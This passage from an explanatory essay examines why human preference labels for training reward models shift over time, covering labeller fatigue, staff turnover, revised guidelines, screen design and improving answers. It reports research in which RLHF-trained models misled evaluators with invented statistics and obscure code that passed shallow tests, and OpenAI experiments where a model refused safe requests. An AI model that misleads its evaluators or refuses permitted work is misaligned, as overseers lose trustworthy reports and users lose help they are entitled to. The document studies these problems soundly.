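| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

They suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in similar ways. This explanation only works if something changed all three students' judgements together. If each student's standards changed independently, labels that two students made on the same day would match no better than labels they made on different days.

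Cooperation is a simpler explanation. The students typically took 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, so to label the same tweet within a minute of one another, they had to stay within a few tweets of each other in the queue, as they might if they were sitting in the same room. The labelling tool hid their labels from one another, but they could still talk. A kappa of 0.98 is very high for independent judgements, especially as the students often disagreed elsewhere about whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

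The average time between labels also rose as other conditions changed, from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last. The later batches overlapped with test deadlines and end-of-semester preparation, and two students finished the last batch the day before a university break from non-academic activities. The four time groups pool all the batches, so comparing them also partly compares early work with late work.

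Abdulmumin and colleagues also suspect that two of the students were labelling without paying much attention. These students' average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the final batches. An attentive labeller could produce the same increase if the mix of tweets changed. Tweets in random order would give an average run of 1.6 with the dataset's overall mix (43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive), and 1.85 in a batch that was 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive.

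Harder tweets seem unlikely to explain the fall in agreement, because neither length nor uncertainty about the language made much difference. A plausible explanation is that students made less effort under exam pressure. But no student labelled the same tweet twice, so the study can't show whether any individual's judgement changed.

### Steady workers and shifting examiners

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence of stability. It analysed nine million labels from people who repeated the same job for weeks or months on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The study tested the claim that such workers get tired or start cutting corners. It found that individual quality was "extremely stable" throughout, and that a worker's first five tasks were enough to predict their long-term quality.

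This is strong evidence against a general decline in effort, and it comes from a far larger sample than any of the repeat-labelling studies. But a worker's judgements can change even if their quality stays steady. A worker who is right 90% of the time in both months may make different mistakes in each. Questions of taste have no correct answer to keep a worker's standards from shifting, so two equally good workers could prefer different answers, and so could one worker at two different times.

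Exam boards have studied changes in examiners' standards for decades, because a student's grade shouldn't depend on which week someone marked the paper. Individual examiners often become harsher or more lenient over a marking period, but a change that shifts all scores equally cancels out in paired comparisons.

Other changes in examiners don't cancel out. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, studied the marking of the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam. As marking progressed, some examiners became more or less accurate, and others changed how they used the points on the scale. In a preference campaign, lower accuracy would appear as a lower noise scale, and changes in how annotators use the rating scale would affect ratings of preference strength.

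*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the examiners of a national English writing test from 2002 to 2014. Their severity and consistency varied enough to be difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one year to the next. Past data became less useful for prediction as the group's membership changed.

Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports more reassuring results. Mathematics marking was fairly stable, while marking of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay marking became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others. The combined effect on students was less than one scaled-score point, on tests with score ranges of 432–582 points. The company has a commercial interest in this result because it sells test-scoring services, but the total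 effect could well be small because a student's score combines many judgements, and opposite changes partly cancel.

The same is roughly true of a reward model that learns from many labellers. If one person comes to prefer shorter answers and another longer ones, the average choice may hardly change. Changes that most labellers share, such as the move from "liking" to "labeling", are the danger, because adding more people doesn't average them out.

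### When the people change

A campaign's average judgement can move even if no individual's does. Let w_i(t) be the share of labels that labeller i supplies in batch t, and let p_i(t) be that person's chance of choosing the longer answer from a given pair. The chance that a label from the whole batch favours the longer answer is

p̄(t) = Σ w_i(t) p_i(t), summed over all labellers.

A change in a person's judgement alters p_i, the rate at which that person makes a given choice. Hiring, departures and changes in who works the most hours alter w_i, each person's share of the labels. Suppose half the labels come from people who choose the longer answer 60% of the time and half from people who choose it 80% of the time, so the average is 70%. If the second group starts supplying four-fifths of the labels, the average rises to 76%, even though everyone judges as before.

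One new labeller can substantially change a small team's results. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced labellers agreed on whether a text was stigmatising for 62% of items. In the next round, a newcomer joined two returning labellers, and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the returning labellers. The average rate was about 40% for all three, but 27% for the returning pair. Someone who saw only the pooled labels might have concluded that the texts had become more stigmatising or the team stricter.

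A project can reduce this effect by training newcomers on old items. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) replaced one of its labellers about halfway through labelling tweets for training data. The replacement first labelled tweets that the others had already done and discussed the disagreements with a researcher. The newcomer started regular work only after agreeing with the others as well as the original three had agreed among themselves. This training passes on the group's existing standard, including any changes to it since the project began.

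The average quality of a workforce can also rise over a campaign without any worker improving, if the weaker workers leave. In an experiment, Hata and colleagues varied the quality they required to accept work. Workers above the threshold carried on at their usual level, and those below it left.

As within a session, comparing each person's late labels with their own early ones separates changes in judgment from changes in who is labeling, provided each person gets equal weight. The result may not apply to the people who left, who might have changed more than those who stayed.

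### When the effort goes

A labeller can also keep the same standards but stop applying them. Joseph Cox reported on the technology site 404 Media in September 2026 that companies supplying contractors to help train OpenAI's models had removed several of them for using AI to do the work (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox, 2026). One contractor said that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught". Another, who had lost their job over it, described needing "a little boost" and taking no joy in the work.

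Cox also spoke to someone who had worked on training models for various AI companies and admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Cox does not say whether any of this work was for OpenAI. The person doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of how much difference careless labelling could make. For a pair of answers with a score gap of 1, careful labellers choose the better answer 73% of the time. If one label in ten is random, that figure drops to 71%, and a reward model fitted to these labels would estimate a gap of 0.89. If one label in ten comes from someone who reverses their real preference, the figure drops to 68% and the estimated gap to 0.78. Most labels still favour the better answer in both cases. But if the share of careless labels grew during a campaign,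 later batches would look noisier even though the careful labellers hadn't changed.

If labellers let a chatbot choose between answers, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences, which may favour some styles of answer more than people do. These labels needn't look noisy. Cox reports that reviewers watch for contractors who finish unusually quickly, and for repetitive words or punctuation typical of AI in their writing, but the second check doesn't work when a labeller only chooses between two answers. Checking agreement could make matters worse, because labellers who rely on the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another, and a developer may mistake that for good work.

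## What happens when the instructions change mid-campaign?

New guidelines are meant to change labellers' judgement, whereas practice and fatigue change it unintentionally. If a developer tells labellers in May to stop rewarding long answers and they comply, their May labels will contradict their March labels, even though they did the job properly both times.

### Why guidelines don't stay fixed

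The original instructions often turn out to be unclear. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers reviewed a sample of labels on unsafe requests every week, looking for gaps in the instructions. They had asked labellers to collect "diverse" answers to each prompt, and had to keep explaining with examples what "diverse" meant. In another experiment, labellers ranked replies to people who mentioned self-harm, and some preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Mu and colleagues attribute this kind of problem to underspecified instructions.

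Sometimes instructions change because a question is too hard to answer. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because labellers had to guess how people would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected group.

Developers also revise instructions to correct faults in the last model, some of which the instructions themselves caused. When someone asked Ouyang's model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect the model hedges like this partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Telling labellers to mark down needless hedging could correct this, but it would contradict the labels already collected.

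A more recent example comes from leaked documents about OpenAI's contractors, reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). According to IBTimes Australia's summary of that report, *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors rate ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7 and try to steer it towards less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language. Critics had accused an earlier model, GPT-4o, of flattering its users. The new targets look like a response to that criticism, though they don't show what earlier contractors had to reward.

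### A step or a slope

A dated revision and a gradual reinterpretation of unchanged text leave different patterns in the labels. Take one fixed pair of answers, and let p(t) be the chance that a labeller prefers the longer one in week t. If the developer revises the guidelines at the start of week T and everyone complies at once, then

p(t) = p₀ before week T, and p(t) = p₁ from week T onwards.

Suppose p₀ is 70% and p₁ is 50%. The developer needs about 93 labels on such pairs from each week to detect this step by comparing the week before with the week after (at the 5% significance level, with 80% power). If labellers instead drift from 70% to 50% over eight weeks, neighbouring weeks differ by only 2.5 points, and the same comparison takes about 5,400 labels a week. Comparing the first week with the last would reveal the drift with far fewer labels, but wouldn't show when it happened.

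A real revision can produce a short slope instead of the formula's step, because some labellers read the new version on the first day and others keep to their old habits for a while. Rules can also change without a new version of the document. Ouyang and colleagues answered labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and any such answer can work as a small amendment. A developer who saves only the official versions will later mistake the effect of those answers for spontaneous drift.

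### Helpfulness first, then truthfulness first

Ouyang and colleagues say that their instructions "evolved over the course of the project", and they describe one difference in detail. When labellers produced the training data, they had to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because "this is what we really care about".

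They did not do this from the start because a model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and the right level of caution depends on the application. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down innocent requests. As an exception to the evaluation rule, labellers could still favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice.

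To see how the change could affect one comparison, suppose a full answer leads a short one by 2 points on helpfulness and trails it by 1.5 on truthfulness. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and truthfulness a weight of 0.5, the full answer leads by 1.25, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that labellers choose it 78% of the time. With the weights swapped, it trails by 0.5, and the prediction falls to 38%. A reward model trained on labels made under the first weighting would steer the policy towards full answers, which evaluators using the second would then mark down. The reward model would also look inaccurate if the developer tested it on the evaluators' labels, even though it had correctly learned the preferences in its training labels.

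The conflict can't have been common enough to spoil the project. In the final evaluations, labellers preferred the largest trained model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should use only the information supplied, 21% of the trained models' answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. So an answer that was good under one set of priorities was probably good under the other on most prompts.

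When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, the models behaved as one would expect from the training labels. They usually followed the user's instructions even when that could do harm, and when asked for toxic text they produced much more of it than GPT-3 did, partly because GPT-3 was worse at following instructions of any kind.

### Safety labels that go out of date

Rules about unsafe requests are especially likely to change. Mu and colleagues consider a chatbot whose developer periodically retrains it to follow updated rules, and warn that human labels can become outdated as models improve and people use them differently.

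Researchers trained one model on outdated safety labels and checked how it refused dangerous requests. Under the current rules, a refusal should be a short apology and a statement that the model can't help, without a lecture. None of the model's refusals had the right style, compared with 93.8% for a model of the same size trained on up-to-date human labels. The two sets of labels may have differed in more than their age, so the changed rules may not account for the whole gap. The model trained on the old labels also refused many safe requests.

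In OpenAI's experiments, safety labels made up only about 1% of the comparisons behind the reward model, yet after the first training run with the new human labels, the policy refused every safe request in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to their instructions, which didn't specify how often the answers to a safe request should include a refusal for labellers to mark down. Only a third of the safe requests had one, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers added bad refusals by hand and trained again, but the corrected model still declined to discuss the best way to steal a base in baseball.

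Their remedy takes most of the safety rules out of the labels. A language model, the grader, reads each answer and estimates the probability that various simple statements about it are true, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". Write φ_i for the probability of statement i and w_i for its weight. The total reward for answer y to prompt x is

R(x,y) = r(x,y) + Σ w_i φ_i(x,y), summed over all statements,

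where r is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To set the weights, the researchers generate artificial answers of known quality, such as a perfect refusal, a preachy one and one that gives the dangerous information. They then adjust the weights until the total reward ranks these answers as the rules require. This takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

When a rule changes, the developer can rewrite the statements or the ranking and refit the weights, and the new rule applies to every answer the policy produces. With human labels, the developer may have to discard old data and collect more. The statements can be quite specific. In the hotline problem, for example, one statement checks whether a reply offers resources such as web links, which the rules discourage in replies to people who mention self-harm.

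Adding these rules to the model with outdated labels raised the share of refusals in the right style from 0.0% to 75.2%, and cut refusals of safe requests by 10%. The style figure is somewhat flattering, because the automatic test used the same kind of statements as the training reward. Researchers also judged some of the larger models by hand, without knowing which was which:

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
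|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness labels only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Explicit rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The remedy works best for rules that break down into statements a grader can check. Mu and colleagues expect more difficulty with criteria such as essay quality. The remedy also needs a capable grader. Their largest was right about 94% of the time on average, and their smallest only 44%. The helpfulness score r still comes from human comparisons, so those labels still become outdated when the definition of helpfulness changes.

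### A rule about who should judge

Guidelines also determine which labellers judge which answers. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change to the rule on skipping prompts at GlobalLogic, a firm whose contractors rate answers from Google's Gemini models. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, contractors used to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. Under the new rule, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they had no knowledge of the subject. They could skip only prompts with a lot of missing information, or harmful content that required special consent. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

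A rule like this can shift the labels even if no annotator's judgment changes, as staff turnover can. Suppose experts choose the correct answer to a technical question 85% of the time, and non-experts only 45%, because the wrong answer looks tidier. If experts supply all the labels at first and non-experts later supply two-thirds of them, the correct answer's share falls from 85% to 58%.

Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) said the change felt like lowering standards to process more data. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. That is a fair point if the developer uses the notes, which make it possible to separate an expert's judgment of the facts from a non-expert's judgment of the layout. Google also said that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms and are used in aggregate to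 measure how well its systems work. So this is a documented change in rating instructions, but not necessarily in the data used to train a reward model.

### The same tweets on five screens

Labels can shift even when the definitions stay the same. *Annotation Sensitivity* had people label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under five screen designs. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to the designs, gave them all the same definitions, and collected three sets of labels per tweet under each design.

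| Screen design | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

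People used both labels least often when both questions were on one screen. When people went through the whole set once for each label, those who had a label in the second pass used it less often than those who had it in the first. The researchers suggest that fatigue may have made people less careful in the second pass.

They then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each design. The classifiers had similar accuracy on test labels from all five designs, at 77% to 80% for offensive language and 68% to 70% for hate speech, averaged over tweets with and without the label. Their predictions differed more. For offensive language, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.86 and 0.90 for any two of the four classifiers from multi-screen designs, but only 0.68 to 0.75 between the single-screen classifier and each of the others. A developer who changed the layout halfway through a project and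 tracked only accuracy could easily miss the effect.

The layout's effect on the labels of individual tweets is less clear than its effect on the overall percentages. For hate speech, alpha between the majority labels from different designs was only 0.48 to 0.60, but two groups using the same design would also have disagreed on many tweets, and the experiment had no such pair of groups to compare.

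Part of this effect should cancel out in paired comparisons, as an examiner's severity does. But the screen can also direct labellers' attention. Ouyang's labellers rated each answer and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it before they ranked the set, and the list changed during the project. If one question is whether an answer expresses a moral judgement, labellers may give preachiness more weight in the ranking that follows, and that change in weighting doesn't cancel out.

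### Standards that form while people judge

Research on how people evaluate model outputs gives reason to doubt that a developer can avoid these problems by writing better guidelines at the start and then leaving them alone. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that helps people write automatic tests for a language model's answers. The user chooses criteria, such as a limit on length, and marks some answers as good or bad. The tool then picks the tests that best match the user's marks.

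Nine practitioners from industry tried the tool. They needed criteria to mark the answers, but marking the answers helped them work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Even participants who started marking before they had settled on any criteria refined their standards as they marked more. Some went back and changed earlier marks. The researchers conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging some answers.

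This was a small qualitative study, and its participants chose their own criteria. Labellers in a campaign apply someone else's criteria, which should keep their standards steadier. But the guideline writers are in much the same position as the participants. They draft the guidelines after seeing the current model's answers, and next month's model will make mistakes they haven't anticipated.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. It asks whether they had changed their standards or were just reacting to those particular outputs. For a reward model, it matters more whether the new criterion would have changed any old labels.

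Consider the summaries of the Reddit post about a first date. Suppose a new model writes a summary that makes fun of the nervous young man, and the developer adds a rule against mockery. If m(y) measures how mocking a summary is, and the rule has weight w, the new score is

r_new(x,y) = r_old(x,y) − w·m(y).

If no earlier summary mocked anyone, m was 0 for both summaries in every old pair, so the old gaps are the same under either score and the old labels remain valid. The developer has only extended the standard to a case that had not come up before. But suppose the developer realises that labellers have been rewarding padding. Many old pairs differed in padding, so the new rule would reverse some of their labels. The participants who revised their earlier marks had found this second kind of problem. They could correct those marks, but labellers in a campaign rarely get old comparisons back.

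Keeping a guideline unchanged does not guarantee stable labels. If it fails to cover a new kind of answer, labellers will make up their own rules, possibly different ones, and nobody will know when they started using them. A written revision at least has a date, and the developer can keep both versions. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies that use language models as judges, covers whether researchers changed their evaluation criteria after tuning the judge, and when they decided to stop. Developers could usefully report the same for human labelling campaigns.

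### Longer rulebooks and AI judges

Guidelines tend to grow, since it is easier to add a rule for each new problem than to rewrite the old ones. Developers now use AI judges for some of the work that labellers do, and there is evidence that the way these judges apply each rule depends on the other rules they are given. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as judges, so their results are about models and not people. The tests used 500 exchanges between users and AI systems, and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave.

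Each judge checked every exchange against one rule at a time and then against all 57 together. In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI says it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, and nearly all the shifts were towards leniency.

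Liao and colleagues also varied the number of rules. A judge assessed each exchange against the whole set and against each rule separately, and violating any one rule counted as violating the set. They called the judge inconsistent on an exchange if its verdict on the whole set didn't match the result from its separate verdicts. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

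That rise doesn't prove that judges become steadily more lenient as the rulebook grows, because more rules also mean more chances for a separate check to find a violation. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of exchanges whenever it checks a rule alone, and never does so when it sees the whole set. If the errors are independent, about 4% of exchanges would be inconsistent with two rules and 68% with 57, even though the judge's treatment of each rule never changed. Comparing the verdicts on each rule alone and among the other 56 gives better evidence of leniency. Even in that comparison, the lenient verdict is sometimes more sensible, since many of the largest shifts were on matters of style, such as being concise or warm.

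Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three of the judges more consistent and two less so. Rewriting the rules helped, as did training a judge to match its own separate verdicts. Mu's method avoids much of the problem by having the grader check one simple statement at a time. A developer who pastes each new rule into one long prompt may unintentionally change the judge's verdicts on old rules.

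## What happens when the compared answers get better?

Even if the labellers and guidelines stay the same, the answers improve from batch to batch, which makes it harder to choose between them. The labels then look noisier, and this is easy to mistake for tiredness or carelessness. But better answers may also change how labellers judge, because labellers can come to expect more or become unable to check what they are reading.

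### Fourteen batches of Llama 2

The best-documented early example is Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how each labeller wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last.

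Over the campaign, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better models, which left labellers choosing between two equally good answers. That probably explains much of the shift, but other things changed during those weeks too. Meta kept adding labellers, and the existing ones became more practised, which may have made them more cautious about claiming a strong preference. The researchers also asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later, and a hard prompt can produce two equally bad answers. The average answer also grew from 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 259.

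The strength ratings correlate with how well a reward model can predict the choice. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and tested both on 1,000 comparisons held out from each batch.

| Labeller's rating of the chosen answer | Accuracy of the safety model on safety comparisons | Accuracy of the helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
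| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All comparisons | 64.5% | 63.2% |

On the closest pairs, both models were only slightly more accurate than chance. A growing share of close pairs therefore lowers overall accuracy even if nothing else changes. For example, an early batch might be split 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% across the four ratings, from strongest to weakest, and a late batch 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The helpfulness model's overall accuracy would then drop from 68% to 62%, even if its accuracy at each rating stayed the same.

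Meta couldn't avoid the close pairs by reusing old comparisons. Like Bai and colleagues, its researchers wanted the reward model to stay accurate as the policy's answers changed, so they collected new labels on the latest models' answers before each round of tuning.

### The arithmetic of shrinking gaps

The Bradley–Terry model predicts noisier labels even if the labellers don't change. The table below keeps the noise scale at 1 and varies only the gap between the two answers' scores. The last column gives the number of labels needed to show which answer people prefer, at the 5% significance level with 80% power.

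| Score gap | Chance of choosing the better answer | Chance that two labellers agree | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% | about 12 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | about 35 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 51% | about 350 |

If the typical gap between the compared answers shrinks from 2 to 0.3 during a campaign, choices will move towards even splits and agreement between labellers will fall almost to chance. Neither change is evidence of drift. If the gap stayed at 2 but the noise scale β fell from 1 to 0.5, making choices more random, the chance of choosing the better answer would be σ(0.5 × 2), or 73%, exactly as if the gap had halved with β still at 1.

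The rising number of labels needed also affects how developers compare model versions. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined human comparisons of models on open-ended tasks and found that many carried so little signal that detecting an improvement would take far more judgements than researchers usually collect. When labellers show no clear preference between two versions, the most likely reason may be too few labels, so the result doesn't show that the models are equally good.

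### Style decides the close calls

Small biases matter more as the quality gap between the two answers shrinks. Suppose the worse answer has a style advantage of 0.5, perhaps because it is longer or sounds more confident. At a quality gap of 2, the better answer wins 82% of the time. At a gap of 1 it wins 62%, and at 0.3 only 45%.

The labellers give style the same weight in all three cases, but the smallest gap in quality is no longer enough to outweigh it. A developer who compared the labels with expert verdicts would see accuracy fall from 82% to 45%, and might wrongly conclude that the labellers had started to give style more weight.

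The bias does the most damage when it consistently favours worse answers. If it favours the better answer as often as the worse one, it mostly averages out, as a preference for the left-hand side does (at a gap of 0.3, the mean of 69% and 45% is 57%). But one version of a model may write longer and slightly less accurate answers than another on nearly every prompt, and random assignment can't correct for that.

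When Touvron and colleagues compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT on factual questions, they noticed some cases in which both answers were correct and labellers preferred Llama 2's for its style. This is a reasonable way to choose between two correct answers, but a pair that ties on correctness gives a reward model no information about how much labellers value correctness. If most new pairs are like this, the reward model has to learn that from older comparisons, in which wrong answers were common.

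### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues measured how much harder the comparisons became over their campaign at Anthropic. They tested a reward model, trained on all their helpfulness data, on held-out comparisons from each phase. It predicted 74% of choices between answers from the initial model. Its accuracy fell to 70% in the next phase, when an early reward model had usually picked the best of 16 candidate answers, and to 67% for answers from policies they updated roughly weekly.

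If every pair in a phase had the same score gap and the reward model had learned it perfectly, the fall from 74% to 67% would correspond to the gap shrinking from 1.05 to 0.71. The same fall would occur if the gap had stayed at 1.05 but labellers' choices had become about a third less sensitive to it. Bai and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart.

The shrinking gap is only one of the three reasons they give for this. Another is that very good answers are rare in the training data, which more labels would fix. The third is that telling two sophisticated answers apart may take more ability than the reward model has. Some labellers may lack that ability too, and collecting more labels from them wouldn't help.

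The harder comparisons were still worth collecting. In a controlled experiment, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the first phase, and the other used an even mixture from all three. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. A batch of labels that a reward model predicts less accurately can therefore be more useful than one it predicts well.

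### Answers that labellers can't check

The arithmetic so far assumes that labellers respond to real differences in quality, even small ones. That assumption fails when they can't tell whether an answer is right. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which are among the easiest falsehoods to catch.

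Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to spot. People judged the model's output from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had produced it. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, which they could consult. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

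RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy but made their errors more convincing. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with a general one. On the programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Reduced effort by evaluators doesn't explain the increase, because they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, up from 540).

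The evaluators' comments and the models' answers suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, the reading model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more believable. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of invented statistics. The programming model, after RLHF, wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests people tried. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The pre-RLHF model's program passed 58% but failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

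None of this is judgement change as defined here, because the evaluators saw both versions during the same study and nothing suggests that they would have judged any particular answer differently a month earlier. Labels can therefore become less accurate even while they fully satisfy stationarity.

There are serious doubts about whether ordinary RLHF causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the reading task. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward arguments only for how convincing they sounded.

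When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and cut passages, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains the lack of learning better than the fall in accuracy. They also found that the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

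Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Their criticism is about how the misleading answers came about, and doesn't challenge the finding that people accepted them. Paid, motivated evaluators with a time limit can become much less accurate when answers become more polished but no more correct. It is unclear how often a normal campaign produces such answers. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

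### Standards that rise with the models

The clearest evidence that judgement itself changes as models improve comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that didn't change, such as dated versions of GPT-4.

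For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. Turnover among voters doesn't explain the rise, because the share still rose by 1.90 points a month when Chen and colleagues compared voters with their own earlier votes. Newcomers' standards rose too, as each month's new voters were 1.25 points more likely than the previous month's to vote "both are bad" on the same pair in their first recorded vote.

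Chen and colleagues explain the votes with a threshold. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and let r be the quality that the voter considers acceptable. The voter rejects both answers when

max(q_a, q_b) < r,

and otherwise picks the better one. If r rises, voters reject more pairs, but their view of which answer is better stays the same. A rising threshold is therefore like an examiner's growing severity, which cancels out when a labeller has to pick one answer.

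The 2024 votes fit this well. Among voters who picked a winner, the share who chose the stronger model showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). The 2023 votes fit less well. By the end of that year, the stronger model's share had dropped several points below its May level, although those months had few votes and covered a small set of early models. Voters also rejected more pairs outright over time, which left a smaller and more select group of votes with a winner, so a flat average could hide some changes in preference.

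It is also unclear whether better models caused the rise. Models on the site improved almost linearly, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. Harder prompts could also explain the rise. Adjusting for language, topic, several signs of difficulty and conversation length lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, but the records don't include the prompts. Voters were no harsher right after seeing a strong model, so if better models raised their standards, it happened slowly.

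Arena's voters are volunteers identified only by network address. Paid labellers with written guidelines may hold steadier standards, but they also spend their working days reading the newest models' answers. The risk of drift is greatest for labels that compare an answer with a standard in the labeller's head, such as Ouyang and colleagues' ratings from 1 to 7 and the safety labels in the Llama 2 campaign. Labellers in that campaign marked both answers as unsafe in 35% of safety comparisons. If their idea of "safe" became stricter during the campaign, that share would rise even for answers of the same kind.

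### Dropping near-ties and editing answers

Meta tried several ways to get more out of its labels as the answers became more alike. For Llama 2, it added a margin m to the reward model's training loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x,w) − r(x,l) − m),

where w is the chosen answer and l the rejected one. In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest rating. This pushed the scores further apart when the labeller reported a strong preference. Accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on the closest pairs stayed at about 54%. The cost is that the strength ratings become part of what the reward model learns. A labeller who grew more cautious with "significantly better" would change the scores without changing a single choice.

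Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta instead trained only on pairs that labellers had rated "significantly better" or "better". It discarded pairs with either of the two weaker ratings, whereas Bai and colleagues had discarded only those with the weakest.

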